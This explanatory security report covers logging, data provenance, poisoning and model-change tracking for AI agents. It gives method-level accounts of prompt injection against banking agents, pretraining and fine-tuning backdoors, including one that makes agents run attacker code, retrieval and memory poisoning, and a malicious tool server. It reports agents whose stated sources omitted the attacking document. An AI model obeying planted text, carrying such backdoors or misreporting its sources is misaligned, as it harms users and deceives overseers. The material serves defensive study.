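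These positions differ mainly in how long the text should be kept after automatic checks have finished with it. A program can read a prompt, count its invisible characters and store only the number. Software would also have to read prompts to meet a requirement in OWASP's draft for detecting jailbreaks spread over several messages, none of which looks malicious alone. To do this, it has to hold the earlier messages at least until the conversation ends.

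The draft's rule is weak because it saves content only when a filter raises an alarm. An attack that the filter misses leaves no text behind, and an investigator is likely to need the text most in those cases. In the invoicing example, the input filter passed the email. The alarm may also come too late. If a second check notices the unusual attachment at step 6, the software must still have the text from step 2 to save it.

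Organisations can compromise by logging only part of the text. Microsoft recommends logging a hash of the prompt and a sanitised sample of its first 80 characters. The sample would show a crude attack typed into a chat window, but not an instruction hidden halfway down a supplier's email. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests logging either a redacted copy or a hash with metadata.

A hash is useful only for finding exact copies. If the software adds the current time to every prompt, no two hashes will match even when the rest of the text is identical. Hashing each document separately works better, because the same malicious email produces the same hash in every task that includes it.

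Companies can also change the logging setting for each request. Cloudflare, which offers a gateway between applications and model providers, lets an application keep metadata such as token counts, cost and duration while discarding the text of the request and response. Another setting turns off the log entry entirely. These options are useful for a request about a named patient, but a programming mistake in the application can also use them to discard logs needed as evidence.

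Metadata without tool arguments is not enough for an agent that can send files or money. A reasonable arrangement would log the arguments and results of every consequential action, identify each document by version and hash, and keep the full context for a short time so that it can still be saved if an alarm comes late. An email can stay in the mailbox. If no one has deleted it, an investigator who has its identifier can read it there and use the hash to confirm that the text is the same.

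### Reconstructing actions from 64 cases

A log can contain the right documents without showing how they relate to an action. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with saved runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do everyday tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. The runs used the benchmark's simulated bank, which has 11 tools, and the agents were three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Before each tool call, the software asked the agent to explain its action and list the inputs it was relying on, using short labels such as "in-3".

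The researchers drew 96 runs without regard to whether an attack had succeeded, and 64 of them contained a suitable action. In each they picked one value, such as the account number in a transfer. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then played the investigator and answered three questions:

1. Does the value appear in the user's own request?
2. Which earlier records contain it?
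3. Which of those records did the agent cite?

The correct answer to the third question is the set of earlier records that contain the value and that the agent cited. The agent cites records by label, so finding this set requires a table that maps each label to its record. Without that table, a reader can find the records that contain the value and see the labels the agent cited, but has no recorded way to match them.

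In one case, an agent read a bill and then sent money to the account number printed on it. It cited "in-3". Sonnet correctly identified "in-3" as the bill both with and without the table. The answer followed from the records only when Sonnet had the table; otherwise it was a guess, though a natural one.

An ordinary accuracy score treats these two answers as equal, so Yun and colleagues also scored whether each answer was exactly what the supplied records justified. Sometimes the justified answer was that the evidence was insufficient. In 28 of the 64 cases, answering the third question required the table. The readers answered in those cases as follows.

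| Reader | Table supplied | Correct and supported | Rightly undecided | Unsupported claim | Unsupported claims that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | No | 0 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Yes | 21 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Sonnet | No | 0 | 2 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Yes | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Sonnet had found every earlier record containing the value in all 64 cases, so poor searching does not explain its 26 unsupported claims. Across all 64 cases, the table raised the number of justified answers from 26 to 49, but the number that agreed with the complete record rose only from 46 to 49. Measuring accuracy alone would have suggested that the table had little effect.

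Asking a second model would not have solved the problem, because without the table, both readers gave the same correct but unsupported answer in 11 cases. Across the 28 cases, replacing labels such as "in-3" with random codes reduced Luna's unsupported claims from 21 to 14 but left Sonnet's at 26.

A simple program that matched text and looked up labels made no errors in any condition. This is unsurprising because the program applied the same rules that defined a correct answer, but it does show that this task doesn't require a language model. Both models gave between 12 and 16 unjustified answers out of 64 even when they had the complete table.

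The study covers 13 tasks in one imaginary bank, with no human investigators. The researchers removed the tables themselves, so the results do not measure how often real logs lack them. But saving the table takes little storage, because each row holds only a label and the location of a record. The deployer has to save it while the agent runs, since nobody can reliably recreate it afterwards.

### Whether a model's explanation is evidence

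Many agents write explanations of their actions. Pillar Security's *Insufficient AI and Agent Interaction Logging* treats a log without these explanations as a security risk, because an investigator could see that an agent used a sensitive tool but not work out why. Pillar sells AI security products, but the concern is fair. However, a saved explanation is also model output, and it may leave out what actually influenced the action.

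In a separate AgentDojo trial with 54 attacked runs, the researchers counted four incidents, all involving GPT-5.4 mini and the same bill-paying task. In all four, the agent's list of sources for its first wrongful action omitted the document that carried the attack, although in two of them the agent had cited that document for an earlier step. The list would have misdirected an investigator who trusted it.

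An attacker can also try to shape the agent's explanation of its actions. One version of the attack text in the main set of runs told the agent to conceal what it was doing. If a planted instruction can make an agent send a file, it can plausibly make the agent describe the transfer as routine.

The explanations did not help the readers find evidence either. When Yun and colleagues added them to the tool log, the number of cases in which Luna found all the earlier records containing the value fell from 60 to 55, and Sonnet's fell from 64 to 63. These differences are too small and uncertain to show that explanations do harm, but adding them gave Luna 18.1% more input to process.

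Explanations are still worth keeping because they are good evidence of what the model wrote, and sometimes of what it had read. If the invoicing agent's explanation mentioned "the verification address", that phrase would lead an investigator to the email. But the investigator would still need to check the claim "I sent the file because the supplier asked for it" against the email, the tool call and any approval. The log should mark explanations as generated by the model so that nobody later mistakes them for records made by the software.

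A more direct way to test whether suspicious text caused an action is to remove the text and run the task again, but this can also fail. Yun and colleagues had one case suitable for the test, and they ran it twice with the text and twice without. The wrongful action did not recur in any of the four runs, so they learned nothing about the text's effect. A deployer would need many repetitions, and even those would show how often the text causes the action, not whether it did so in the original incident.

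### When entries are missing

All of this assumes that the software writes the log entries it should. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search and summarise a company's documents, sometimes failed to record in its audit log that it had read and summarised a file. Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of the security firm Pistachio, disclosed the fault in August 2025. Microsoft fixed it that month, and Korman criticised the company for not planning to notify its customers.

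The fix applied only to new entries and could not restore the missing ones. For a customer investigating a leak from early 2025, a file's absence from the Copilot log therefore doesn't prove that nobody obtained its contents through Copilot. The gap was also hard to notice from the log itself, because a missing entry looks the same as no activity. Techniques that detect later tampering would not have helped, since nobody had altered the log.

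A deployer can look for such gaps by performing a harmless action and checking what the log records. For example, an employee could ask the assistant to summarise a file created for the test, and a colleague could then search the audit log for that file. The test should use several wordings of the request and be repeated after every update. Administrative actions need testing too. For an agent built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents, staff could change a test agent's settings, share the agent and publish it, then check that the log records each action under the right name.

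Comparing counts from two systems is another useful check. If the mail server accepted 212 messages from the invoicing agent's account last week and the agent's log has 209, three messages need explaining. This works only when the two systems write their records independently. If the mail server's entries come from the agent's own software, both counts will probably be wrong by the same amount.

Some gaps in the logs are deliberate, because tracing tools often save storage by keeping only a sample of tasks, such as one in every hundred. A sample is usually enough to find out why a service is slow, but it is a poor choice for security, because at that rate a single attack would have a 99% chance of going unrecorded. A deployer can sample routine searches, but it should keep records of every task in which an agent sends data out, moves money or changes permissions.

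### What locally run models leave behind

When an employee runs an open-weight model on a laptop, no provider has a second copy of the conversation, and the records that remain depend on the program. Ollama, which people often use from a command line, stores downloaded model files under names based on their hashes, so an investigator can work out which model was on the machine. It also keeps a history of prompts typed at the command line, but not the model's replies. When another application sends the request, Ollama's server log typically records the time and duration but not the text. LM Studio, which has a chat window, saves whole conversations as files.

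An investigator may therefore be able to show that a model was in use at 3 p.m. but not what anyone asked it. The application that sent the request may have kept its own history, and the operating system may have recorded which documents were open, but the user can usually delete all of these records.

A company that wants its staff to use local models can avoid most of this by running the model on a shared server behind a gateway that writes the log entries. This setup keeps employees' data from outside providers while letting the company record the same fields it would for a hosted model. A model on a personal laptop will still bypass the gateway.

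## Checking where data comes from and whether it is sound

A full trace of the invoicing incident shows that email M-552 reached the agent. It does not show whether the supplier wrote the email, whether anyone altered it on the way, or whether the bank details were correct. Each of these questions needs a different check. Provenance is the data's recorded history. Integrity means that the data has not changed since some earlier moment. Validity means that the data is accurate and suitable for how someone wants to use it.

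Data can pass one check and fail another. Last year's price list may be an unaltered file from the right department and still be wrong for this year's customers, while a paragraph copied from an unknown website may be accurate. The terms also vary in meaning. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), an information sheet from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, uses a definition of integrity that includes provenance and conformity with business rules. A deployer whose supplier promises "data integrity" should therefore ask which checks the supplier carries out.

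### Hashes, signatures and a false bulletin

The simplest integrity check uses a hash, a short code computed from a file. The insurer can store the hash of a policy document when the underwriting department approves it, and its software can compute the hash again before using the document. If the hashes differ, the file has changed. But this check won't detect a change if an attacker can replace both the file and the stored hash.

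A digital signature closes that gap by tying the hash to a secret key:

1. The underwriting department has two linked keys, which are very long numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key, with a certificate that states whose key it is.
2. When the department approves a document, its software computes the document's hash.
3. The software combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature, and stores the signature with the document.
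4. Before the search system accepts the document, it computes the hash of the copy it received.
5. It then uses the public key to test whether the signature fits that hash. The test fails if anyone has changed the document or signed it with a different key.

An attacker can alter the document and compute a new hash, but can't produce a signature that fits without the private key.

Now suppose an attacker sends the department a forged circular from the insurance regulator. An employee believes it and writes in a bulletin that home policies used to exclude burst geysers, but that they all cover them after a ruling on 2 September. The department signs the bulletin. Its hash matches, its signature is valid and its provenance record correctly names the department, but the bulletin is false, and the assistant will tell customers that they are covered.

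The valid signature shows only that someone with the department's key signed exactly this text. To catch the error, someone has to compare the claim with a source the attacker doesn't control, such as the regulator's own website. The NSA sheet warns similarly about content credentials, which are signed records of a media file's origin and edits. They help a reader judge whether the file is authentic, but they don't show that its content is true.

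### What the 2025 information sheet recommends

The US National Security Agency wrote the sheet with the FBI, CISA and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, although much of it concerns training data that most of them will never see. It covers three areas of risk.

The data supply chain is a risk because developers train models on data that other people collected. Some image datasets are just lists of web addresses. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and change what later users of the dataset download. The sheet calls this split-view poisoning and estimates that an effective attack costs roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. Hashes work well against this attack because the person who compiled the list can publish a hash of each item, and later users can discard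 anything that doesn't match.

Hashes don't help against frontrunning poisoning. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its text twice a month at known times, so an attacker can make a malicious edit just before a snapshot. Volunteers may correct the page soon afterwards, but the false text stays in the published copy, and its hash will still match. According to the sheet, an attacker could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. It recommends taking the snapshot in random order or freezing edits until someone has reviewed them. Ordinary web crawls have no curators to review edits, so the sheet suggests trusting a claim only when it appears on many separate sites.

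The sheet's discussion of maliciously modified data covers deliberate poisoning and planted false information, as well as accidental problems such as missing metadata and duplicates. Its advice includes searching for statistical outliers, filtering data before every training run and adding clean examples until they outnumber the poisoned ones.

Data drift occurs when the data a working system receives stops resembling its training data. For example, an upstream program might switch from miles to kilometres. The speed of a change is a weak guide to its cause, although according to the sheet, gradual change is probably drift and abrupt change is probably an attack. The switch to kilometres is abrupt without being an attack, and the network of fake accounts that misled the travel assistant could have sent its ratings slowly over a year. A sudden change is better treated as a reason to check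 the provenance records for a new source or an altered format.

The sheet also lists ten general steps. The table gives a view of how far a deployer can follow them when someone else hosts the model.

| Recommended step | What the deployer can do |
|---|---|
| Use reliable sources and track provenance | All of it for its own documents, memory and tools |
| Verify integrity with hashes | All of it for files it holds |
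| Sign data and each revision | All of it for documents its own staff approve |
| Use trusted infrastructure | Its own machines only |
| Classify data and control access | All of it, including which data may go to the provider |
| Encrypt data | In its own storage and on the way to the provider |
| Store data securely | Its own copies only |
| Use privacy-preserving techniques | Mask personal details before sending them; the methods for private training are up to the provider |
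| Delete data securely | Its own copies only |
| Repeat risk assessments | All of it, but with limited information about the model |

The deployer can only ask the developer about the model's training data. The sheet says that developers should provide assurances about their sources and certify that the data contained nothing they knew to be compromised. This certification is useful, but it doesn't rule out poisoned data that the developer failed to notice.

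### Poisoned pretraining data

During pretraining, a model learns from an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web. An attacker who plants text there can try to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers used to assume that the attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

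Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received proportionally more clean text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by random tokens. A successful backdoor would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

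Poisoning the training data with 100 documents did not work, but 250 documents worked at every model size. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The result weakens the case for the NSA sheet's advice to outnumber poisoned examples with clean ones. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. Training on clean data after the poisoned data slowly weakened one of their pretraining backdoors, so the order of the data seems to matter more than the proportion that is poisoned.

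The experiment doesn't show that 250 web pages can take over a commercial chatbot. Producing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, and the largest model was small by current standards. The pretrained models also did not go through post-training, in which a developer teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Anthropic adds that the attacker's main obstacle is getting text into the training set. Someone who could guarantee that one web page was included could simply make that page longer.

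Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour in models that also went through post-training. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The most effective poison was ordinary prose, such as notes on software changes, that stated as fact that a certain kind of file path calls for a certain command. That command downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server.

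After all the clean training, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests that contained such a path. The rate for a single attempt is lower. Without a trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples. They also scored about as well as unpoisoned models on tests of ordinary ability, so a deployer's acceptance tests would probably not reveal the backdoor.

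This attack took far more text than the gibberish one. At 0.1%, the poison amounted to about half a million documents. With 2,500 documents and a rarer trigger, the command appeared for 1.4% of requests in a single training run. At 0.1%, success rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%, but nobody has shown that this trend holds for models hundreds of times larger. The command was also a fixed string, and a backdoor that adapts to each victim may be harder to plant.

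Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they run, since no one can guarantee clean training data. A deployer can do this without knowing where the model came from. The insurer's chat agent has no tool for running programs, so it couldn't carry out this command even if its model had the backdoor.

### Fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, such as a company's past customer chats. The deployer chooses this data and can check it. The number of bad examples that would be dangerous depends heavily on the behaviour an attacker wants the model to learn.

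*SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 training runs meant to plant hidden tool calls in a 4-billion-parameter model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. But *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports over 90% success at undermining refusals by poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) in a set of 24,500 examples. A reviewer who read 200 examples from that set at random would have a roughly even chance of seeing at least one poisoned example, and would still have to recognise it.

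A deployer should record who supplied each example and limit how many any one source can contribute. It can then check new or anonymous sources more closely instead of relying on a random sample.

Later clean training may or may not remove a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, clean preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two responses, deactivated the backdoor. The backdoor Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining was almost unchanged by the same kind of training, going from 92.0% to 91.3%. The two backdoors had different purposes and starting points, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

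### Retrieved documents

A document store is easier to poison than a model because the attacker doesn't need to influence any training. The search ranks passages by how closely they match the question, so a false passage only has to match one question better than some of the genuine passages do, almost regardless of how many other documents the store holds.

The best-known attack, PoisonedRAG, combines text that resembles the expected question with text that supports the false answer. *TRIS* (2026) summarises its success rate as more than 90% with five such texts per question. These experiments typically use large stores, such as the Wikipedia collections of about 2.7 million and 5.2 million passages in *Divide and Doubt* (2026), which follows the PoisonedRAG design.

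*ToxicRAG* (2026) uses one poisoned document per question. The document states that an older answer used to be correct, gives a made-up reason for the change and attributes the new answer to an authority, much like the insurer's false bulletin. It contains no instruction to the model, so a filter for prompt injections has little to detect. Poisoned documents could also affect the answer without ranking first in the search.

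All of these attackers could add documents to the store and knew which questions they were targeting. *Divide and Doubt* froze its store during testing, whereas staff at a real company correct and delete documents. *ToxicRAG* covered 100 questions per dataset and four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and did not test defences based on provenance. The success rates are therefore poor estimates of how often an attack on the insurer would work, but they are reason enough not to rely on a store's size for protection.

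The insurer should first check who can write to the store. Only the underwriting department can add policy documents, but claims notes may contain text from customers, who can write anything. If each passage is labeled with its source, the software can answer questions about coverage using only signed policy documents. It can also send a question to a person when two approved passages conflict. This would catch the false bulletin as long as the original exclusion clause was still in the store and the search retrieved both.

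### Agent memory

Memory can turn one bad input into a lasting problem. For example, an agent might read an email claiming that the user wants all outgoing invoices copied to an outside address. Without memory, the agent may leak one invoice. If it saves the claim as a preference, it may leak every later invoice, even after the email has left its context.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, on 3,240 cases. In each case, they gave the agent a task containing poisoned material and checked whether a false entry had reached its memory. They then asked a related question in a new session to see whether a stored entry changed what the agent did.

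| Agent | False entry stored | Stored entry affected the later session | Both (calculated from the averages for each attack type) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34% | 17% | about 5% |
| Hermes | 67% | 65% | about 43% |

Both agents ran on the same model, so the gap comes from how they handle memory. Hermes is set to save information more readily than OpenClaw and to load its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, which makes it easier to poison. OpenClaw looks in its memory only when it decides to search.

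Dash and colleagues tried four prompt-injection filters. The best detected 84% of attacks with explicit signs, such as "remember this", but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records of past work. *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark of 1,227 hand-checked cases, also found that checks made when an agent saves a memory were much less effective against attacks subtler than direct corruption.

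Dash and colleagues used only one model in their test. For email, web and chat tasks, they gave the agent the poisoned text in a labelled block instead of letting it find the text with a tool. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) similarly notes that an earlier attack, claimed to insert false memories with over 95% success, was tested largely in idealised settings.

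In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tracked the effects of poisoned data over a longer period. They ran agents through 155 sequences of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, some up to 60 sessions long, and added an attacker's text to a single tool result. Each session began with a fresh context, so the text could affect later sessions only through memory. All five memory systems they tested were susceptible, though to very different degrees. Sometimes the original entry stayed in memory and the agent kept retrieving it. Other times, the agent acted on the entry and then saved a record of its actions, which created a new poisoned entry.

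Dash and colleagues recommend narrowly restricting what an agent may save and recording where each entry came from. The software could then keep an entry labelled "from email M-552" as background information but block its use as a user's payment preference.

### Tool results

A tool result can come from a trusted system and still contain text written by an attacker. The insurer may run its own ticket system over an encrypted connection, so it can be confident that nobody altered a ticket in transit, but a customer still wrote the text. Provenance is therefore more useful when it identifies who could have written each field, since the name of the system that returned it is often too broad.

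The software that provides the tool also needs checking. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) describes the risks of servers that connect agents to outside services. All three work for companies that sell related products, but their examples are concrete. To list a server in the protocol's registry, a developer has to prove ownership of a code repository or web domain. This checks where the server comes from, but nobody has to review what its code does. An unofficial server for the email service Postmark secretly copied every email sent through it to attackers. The agent's log might well have recorded each email as a success, so the email service's list of recipients would have been a better place to look for the extra recipient.

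A developer can also change a server after users trust it. A deployer that runs the server itself can store a hash of the approved version and refuse to start any other. If the server runs on someone else's machine, the deployer can compare the current tool descriptions with the approved ones, but the code behind them may change without any visible sign.

The best way to check validity is often to compare the data with a record that the tool can't edit. Before the invoicing agent prepares a payment, ordinary software can compare the account number in the email with the one on file. If they differ, an employee can phone the supplier on a number the company already had.

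### After a bad source comes to light

Suppose the insurer learns in October that the regulator's circular was a forgery. Provenance records let its staff find everything the circular affected: the bulletin, the three passages the software cut from it, the embeddings of those passages, some cached answers and a summary in an agent's memory. They then search the traces for the passages' identifiers and find 41 conversations in which the model received one of the passages. Those customers may need a correction. Darapaneni and colleagues call such a chain, from source data to an action and its effects, decision–action lineage.

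The staff should quarantine the bad material before deleting anything, by removing it from search and memory while keeping a copy that investigators can read. Next they rebuild the search index from the remaining documents, because deleting a file from a folder can leave its passages and embeddings in the index. They also clear the cached answers and ask the 41 questions again.

Without provenance records, staff would have to work backwards from a wrong answer. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) proposes a method for this. The software retrieves the passages closest to the question, identifies those responsible for the wrong answer, and repeats the search until no poisoned text remains among the top results. The method starts from reported wrong answers, so it can miss a document that corrupts answers nobody has reported.

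A filter that blocks bad passages when the model answers doesn't solve this problem either. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) points out that such filters often don't show staff what to remove from the store. The paper argues for tracing the exact span of poisoned text, which would let the insurer delete one false sentence and keep the rest of a long manual.

Memory is harder to clean because deleting the original entry leaves any copies the agent has made. Each new entry should list the older entries that were in the context when the agent wrote it. If the agent often reads many entries at once, these lists will flag some sound entries, but staff can review those in quarantine.

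These repairs depend on provenance records that an attacker cannot rewrite without being detected. The NSA sheet recommends a signed ledger where people can add entries but not change old ones, similar to the hash chains that protect logs. Each correction to the data becomes a new entry, so an investigator can see both versions and who made the change.

A bad example can't simply be deleted from a fine-tuned model, because its effect is spread through the weights. The deployer has to fine-tune again from the model it started with, leaving out the bad source, so it needs to have kept that model and the exact list of examples. If the poison was in the provider's pretraining data, the deployer can't redo that training, but it can restrict what the agent may do and replace the model.

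## Tracking changes to models and their settings

A model change is any change to weights, system prompt, settings, routing, tools or serving software that can alter what a deployment does. People are unlikely to overlook the replacement of a poisoned model, but most changes are smaller, and many happen on the provider's servers, where the deployer can't see them.

### Hard cases

The definition is wide because behaviour can change while the parts that people usually call "the model" stay the same.

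| Case | What stays the same | Why it is a model change |
|---|---|---|
| New weights under an old name | The name in the deployer's code | A different model answers |
| One edited line in the system prompt | The weights | The line is part of every context |
| A new routing rule | Every server and its software | Some requests now reach a different server |
| A different chip or compiler | The weights and the prompt | Small rounding differences can change which token comes next |
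| A changed filter threshold | What the model writes | The filter lets through text that it used to block |

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of the first case. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected the name Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. It announced this in a public changelog, but a program that kept requesting the old name could have received the new model's answers without any change to its own code.

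The chip and compiler can affect a model's output. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran two open-weight models on their own machines and through several hosting services, always taking the most probable token. Across 100 questions, the services' outputs never exactly matched the local ones.

Random sampling can produce different answers to the same question, so two different answers are not evidence that the model has changed. A new policy document changes the data, so the provenance record should cover it.

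Under this definition, a busy provider may make dozens of model changes a week, too many to run every safety test after each one. But recording a change takes little effort, and staff can use the record to decide which changes to test and to identify possible causes when something goes wrong.

### Why changes matter for security

A safeguard test, like a capability score, is evidence only about the configuration that was tested. The insurer's August test of its chat agent covers one model version, one reasoning setting and system prompt 12, with the provider's filter on. If someone lowers the reasoning setting in October, the agent may be just as safe, but the insurer has not tested the new configuration.

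Changing a model for one purpose can also affect how it behaves on unrelated tasks. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) fine-tuned a small model on programming examples. After a single pass through the examples, their statistical test could detect the change more than half the time from the way the model continued Wikipedia paragraphs. They didn't measure the effect on safeguards, but a deployer has no good reason to assume that safeguards would be unaffected.

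An attacker may also make the change. Zhang and colleagues list a compromised update system, a tampered runtime environment and a compromised model repository among the threats to a running application. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of xAI's Grok with a modified system prompt. The explanations given at the time were rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. Users who saw only the answers would have had trouble telling sabotage from a mistake, but the company could distinguish them using a record of who changed the prompt and who approved the change.

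### Fixed and moving version names

Many providers offer a model under both a moving name, which points to the current version, and a fixed name, which usually includes a date or version number. Using the fixed name is called version pinning. With a moving name, the deployer gets the provider's fixes for new jailbreaks automatically, but the model can change without notice, so earlier test results may no longer apply. Pinning is usually the better choice for an agent that pays out money, as long as someone regularly tests newer versions and moves to them.

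A deployer can't pin a model version forever, because providers retire old versions. It then has to move by the provider's date, whether or not it has finished testing. The insurer should record the announced retirement date in its inventory and plan backwards from it. If a full round of tests and repairs takes six weeks, four weeks' notice is too short.

If requests for the old version fail after its retirement date, the agent stops working and staff notice immediately. A redirect like Together AI's instead keeps the agent running on a model that the deployer may never have tested. The deployer's software can guard against this by checking the model identifier in each response and stopping if it isn't on the approved list, but this only works if the provider reports the identifier accurately.

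A fixed name also normally covers only the weights, which tends to be less than customers think. The provider can still change the servers, the software that selects tokens, and any filter it runs itself. If a deployer runs an open-weight model on its own machines, no outside party can alter or retire it, but the deployer has to make any fixes itself.

### Prompt registries

A prompt registry is a list of approved system prompts, with the text, hash, approver and test results for each. Before the chat agent sends a request, its software hashes the system prompt and looks up the hash in the registry. If the hash isn't there, the software can block the request or raise an alarm.

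The hash should cover only the fixed part of the prompt. If the software inserts today's date or the customer's name before computing the hash, the result will almost never match. The comparison should also run outside the agent's own program, such as in the gateway that forwards requests to the provider. Someone who can edit the running prompt may well be able to switch off a check in the same program.

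*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a stricter version for banks. A scanner reads each agent's configuration on a schedule and whenever someone edits it. It records the model's identifier and version hash, the tools, and the system prompt's hash. The log records each passed test with the hash of the prompt the agent was using. An agent can't run unless its inventory entry is marked as validated, and a new model version can remove that mark automatically.

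The block also extends to agents that depend on the one with the problem. In a simulation with 17 agents, one failure blocked the 6 agents downstream of it and left the other 10 working. This shows that the rule works as designed, but it doesn't measure how often the rule would stop useful work at a real bank. The system also detects new model versions by querying the provider, so it will miss any change the provider doesn't report.

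### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

Sometimes the provider doesn't know about the change either. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three faults in its serving systems made Claude's answers worse in August and September of that year.

The first began on 5 August, when a routing error sent some ordinary requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic was preparing for requests with a context of up to a million tokens. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

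Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", meaning follow-up messages tended to go to the server that had handled the first one. As a result, some users received many bad answers while others saw nothing wrong.

The second bug began on 25 August with a faulty configuration of some servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a reply to an English question might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic rolled the configuration back on 2 September.

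The third bug had been hidden by a workaround for an earlier problem. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token. One part of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and another used 32-bit numbers, so the two parts could rank different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, thinking it was no longer necessary. This exposed the third bug, which was in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on factors such as how many requests the chip was processing together and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic rolled the new code back for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September. It also rolled the code back for Sonnet 4, although it could not reproduce the bug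 there.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't open the investigation that found the bugs until late that month. It had been testing Claude with benchmarks and safety evaluations, and releasing changes to small groups first. Anthropic says this wasn't enough, partly because the evaluations were noisy and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which hides the fault in the final score. Privacy controls also limited when engineers could read users' conversations, so they often couldn't examine the bad answers. They had no clear way to connect complaints to recent changes, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately linked them to that day's routing change.

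A good change record would have helped most with that last problem. If Anthropic's staff could have compared the complaints with a list of every change, including routine ones, the routing change would have been an obvious possible cause. But the list would probably have been long, and the earliest complaints were hard to tell from the usual ones.

### How many samples it takes

A fault that affects 0.8% of requests is hard to find by checking a few answers. The chance that a random sample of *n* requests contains no faulty one is 0.992ⁿ, so a sample needs 373 requests to have a 95% chance of including at least one. For other small shares, dividing 3 by the share gives a quick estimate of the sample size needed for the same chance. The table applies the exact calculation to the misrouting figures.

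| Share of Sonnet 4 requests misrouted | Where and when | Samples for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | Worst hour, 31 August | 18 |
| 0.8% | From 5 August | 373 |
| 0.18% | Peak on Amazon's Bedrock service | About 1,660 |
| Under 0.0004% | Google's Vertex AI service | At least about 750,000 |

The samples have to be independent. Because of the sticky routing, 373 messages from one long conversation might provide little more information than a single sample.

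Sampling a faulty answer is also much easier than recognising one. If only one in ten misrouted answers were visibly worse, the tester would need about 3,700 samples for the same chance of including a visibly worse one.

Average scores are even worse at revealing the bug. Suppose a healthy model passes 80% of a benchmark's questions and a misrouted one passes 40%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall score falls from 80% to 79.68%. A tester would need roughly 250,000 answers from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that drop from ordinary variation, at the usual 5% false-alarm rate. With 16% misrouted, the score falls to 73.6%, and about 700 answers from each period are enough. An evaluation could therefore easily miss the bug for weeks and then detect it on the day misrouting peaks.

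### One line in a system prompt

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another series of complaints, this time about Claude Code, to three changes in the product around the model. None of the changes affected the API, which other companies' programs use to access Claude.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of thinking could make the program appear frozen. It told users about the change, but most kept the new default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

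On 26 March Anthropic released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made the clearing repeat on every later turn, so Claude kept working while losing the record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. The code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments hid the symptoms from Anthropic's staff, who took more than a week to confirm the cause. They fixed the bug on 10 April.

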